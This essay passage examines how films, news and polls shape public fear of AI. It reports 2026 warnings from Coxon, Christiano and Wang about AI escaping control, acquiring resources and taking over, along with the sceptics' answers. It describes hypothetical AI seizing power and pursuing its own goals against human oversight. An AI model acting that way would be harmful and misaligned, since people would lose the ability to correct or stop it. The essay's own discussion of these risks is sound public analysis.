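Many researchers blame films for the public's picture of AI. Yoshua Bengio has complained about how the *Terminator* films portray AI, and Zador and LeCun mention the same films in the title of their article. Bengio also warns that AI could escape human control, so such complaints are not always attempts to play down the danger. A researcher who expects an AI to pursue its goal with indifference to people has good reason to dislike films about angry robots, because audiences might overlook the danger from an AI that shows no hatred.

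The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, ran a project on AI narratives with Cave and Dihal's research centre. It concluded in a 2018 report that popular stories tend to give AI a human-like body and to describe its effects as either wonderful or terrible. The project did not measure how much those stories changed anyone's opinion.

There are some signs that fiction influences how people picture AI. A quarter of the descriptions that Cave and colleagues collected mentioned robots, although most AI has no body. But only 14 of the 622 people who described AI mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. Six named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps only because its title contains the words they had been asked to explain. This does not rule out an effect, because people may forget where they got an idea. Cave and colleagues thought the numbers were too small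 to support any conclusion.

In a 2018 study of attitudes to "killer robots", the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films might have caused the opposition, or people who already distrusted such machines might have enjoyed the films more. To separate these explanations, researchers could show a film about machine rule to a randomly chosen half of a group, show the other half something else, and question everyone again months later.

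News about AI probably explains recent changes in opinion better than old films do. More Americans feared extinction in June 2025 than in March, and *The Terminator*, which came out in 1984, is unlikely to be the reason. A familiar film may still influence how people understand the news.

Films may also contribute less to the fear of slavery than their plots suggest. In *The Terminator*, the machines keep some prisoners alive to work, but Theusch remembered the killing.

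### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), he expected AI systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Infostart's Hungarian report *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) adds that people could lose control by the end of 2027 in the most extreme scenarios he described.

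In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), Coxon himself said the development of AI "doesn't look that different" from the film *Terminator*. But his concern seems to have started with a philosophy book, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he came across at school, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026).

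In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in Toronto. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and put the risk for 2027 alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thought the chance of a takeover would be about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

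In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as humans do now. In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors could not keep their environment habitable.

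Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis by warning that superintelligence would arrive soon. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they were, or of AI that improved itself without limits. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He did not think a handover was inevitable, and he accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for assuming it was.

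None of the three warned mainly about enslavement. Coxon warned about extinction, and Wang about disempowerment, which people might bring on themselves by handing over decisions. Christiano's warning comes closest to the old fear of machine masters, because anyone who survived such a takeover would live under a power they could not remove. If the AI systems governed people, that would be subjugation, but his definition does not require the systems to want anything from people or make them work.

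Some of the public response came closer to the idea of machine rulers. Jon Favreau, a podcaster and former speechwriter for President Obama, urged politicians to stop companies from "handing over control of humanity to superintelligent machines". The journalist Jemele Hill compared the situation to a disaster film in which everyone ignores a scientist's warning about a meteor. Her comparison is closer to what most researchers fear, which is that AI could destroy people without trying to rule them.

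### What the sceptics answered

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already complained in August that much of what AI developers said was "filled with doom". He could not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs and make humanity largely irrelevant would hurry to build it. He also distrusted the idea that AI was so dangerous that only a few people should control it. He proposed giving superintelligence to everyone so that no person or company had too much power.

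The question about motives is fair to ask of AI companies, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since a company caught in the prisoner's dilemma Russell described might build AI it believed to be dangerous. Sharing superintelligence widely addresses the fear of human masters better than the fear of AI masters. If millions of people's AI systems had the same hidden flaw, sharing would protect against AI masters only if the systems had different goals and kept one another in check.

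Other sceptics rejected the scenario itself. The Persuasion article discussed earlier denied that AI systems would develop goals of their own, and Live Science pointed to their dependence on electricity, chips and technicians. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, made the more practical objection that Coxon had not explained what anyone was supposed to do about the threat.

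Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shared some of the concern. According to Infostart, he called for extraordinary caution because developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them and are sometimes surprised by the results. But he also saw a reason to keep developing AI quickly, since people might need advanced AI to defend themselves against other AI systems.

Politicians were divided too. After Wang's warning, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump opposed slowing down because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The September CBS News poll suggests that many Americans would partly agree with both. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but respondents did want it to slow down. These views might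 be compatible with a ban on superintelligence, since it would not affect ordinary AI.

### Belief and risk

The share of people who expect AI to destroy humanity, whether 53% or zero, is weak evidence of how likely that is. Public fear can be out of proportion to risk; many people are more afraid of flying than of driving, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. Most poll respondents have no special knowledge of how AI might behave, and many are probably repeating the same news stories, so their agreement adds little evidence.

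AI researchers know more than the public, and their warnings deserve more weight, but their percentages are also judgements rather than measurements. The figures refer to different things. Christiano's 10% is for a takeover in a single year, which some people might survive. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for everyone dying within a decade. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Averaging them would make no sense, and none is an estimate of the chance of enslavement.

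Public belief can still affect the risk, because governments respond to voters. In the British survey, 62% of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some thought nobody would ask them, and others thought technology would advance whatever anyone did. "It's going to evolve," Theusch said of AI in 2026, and he did not think he could control it. If enough people agree with him, companies and governments will face less pressure to keep AI under control. But about eight in ten Americans in the same poll wanted their government to make sure AI stayed under control.
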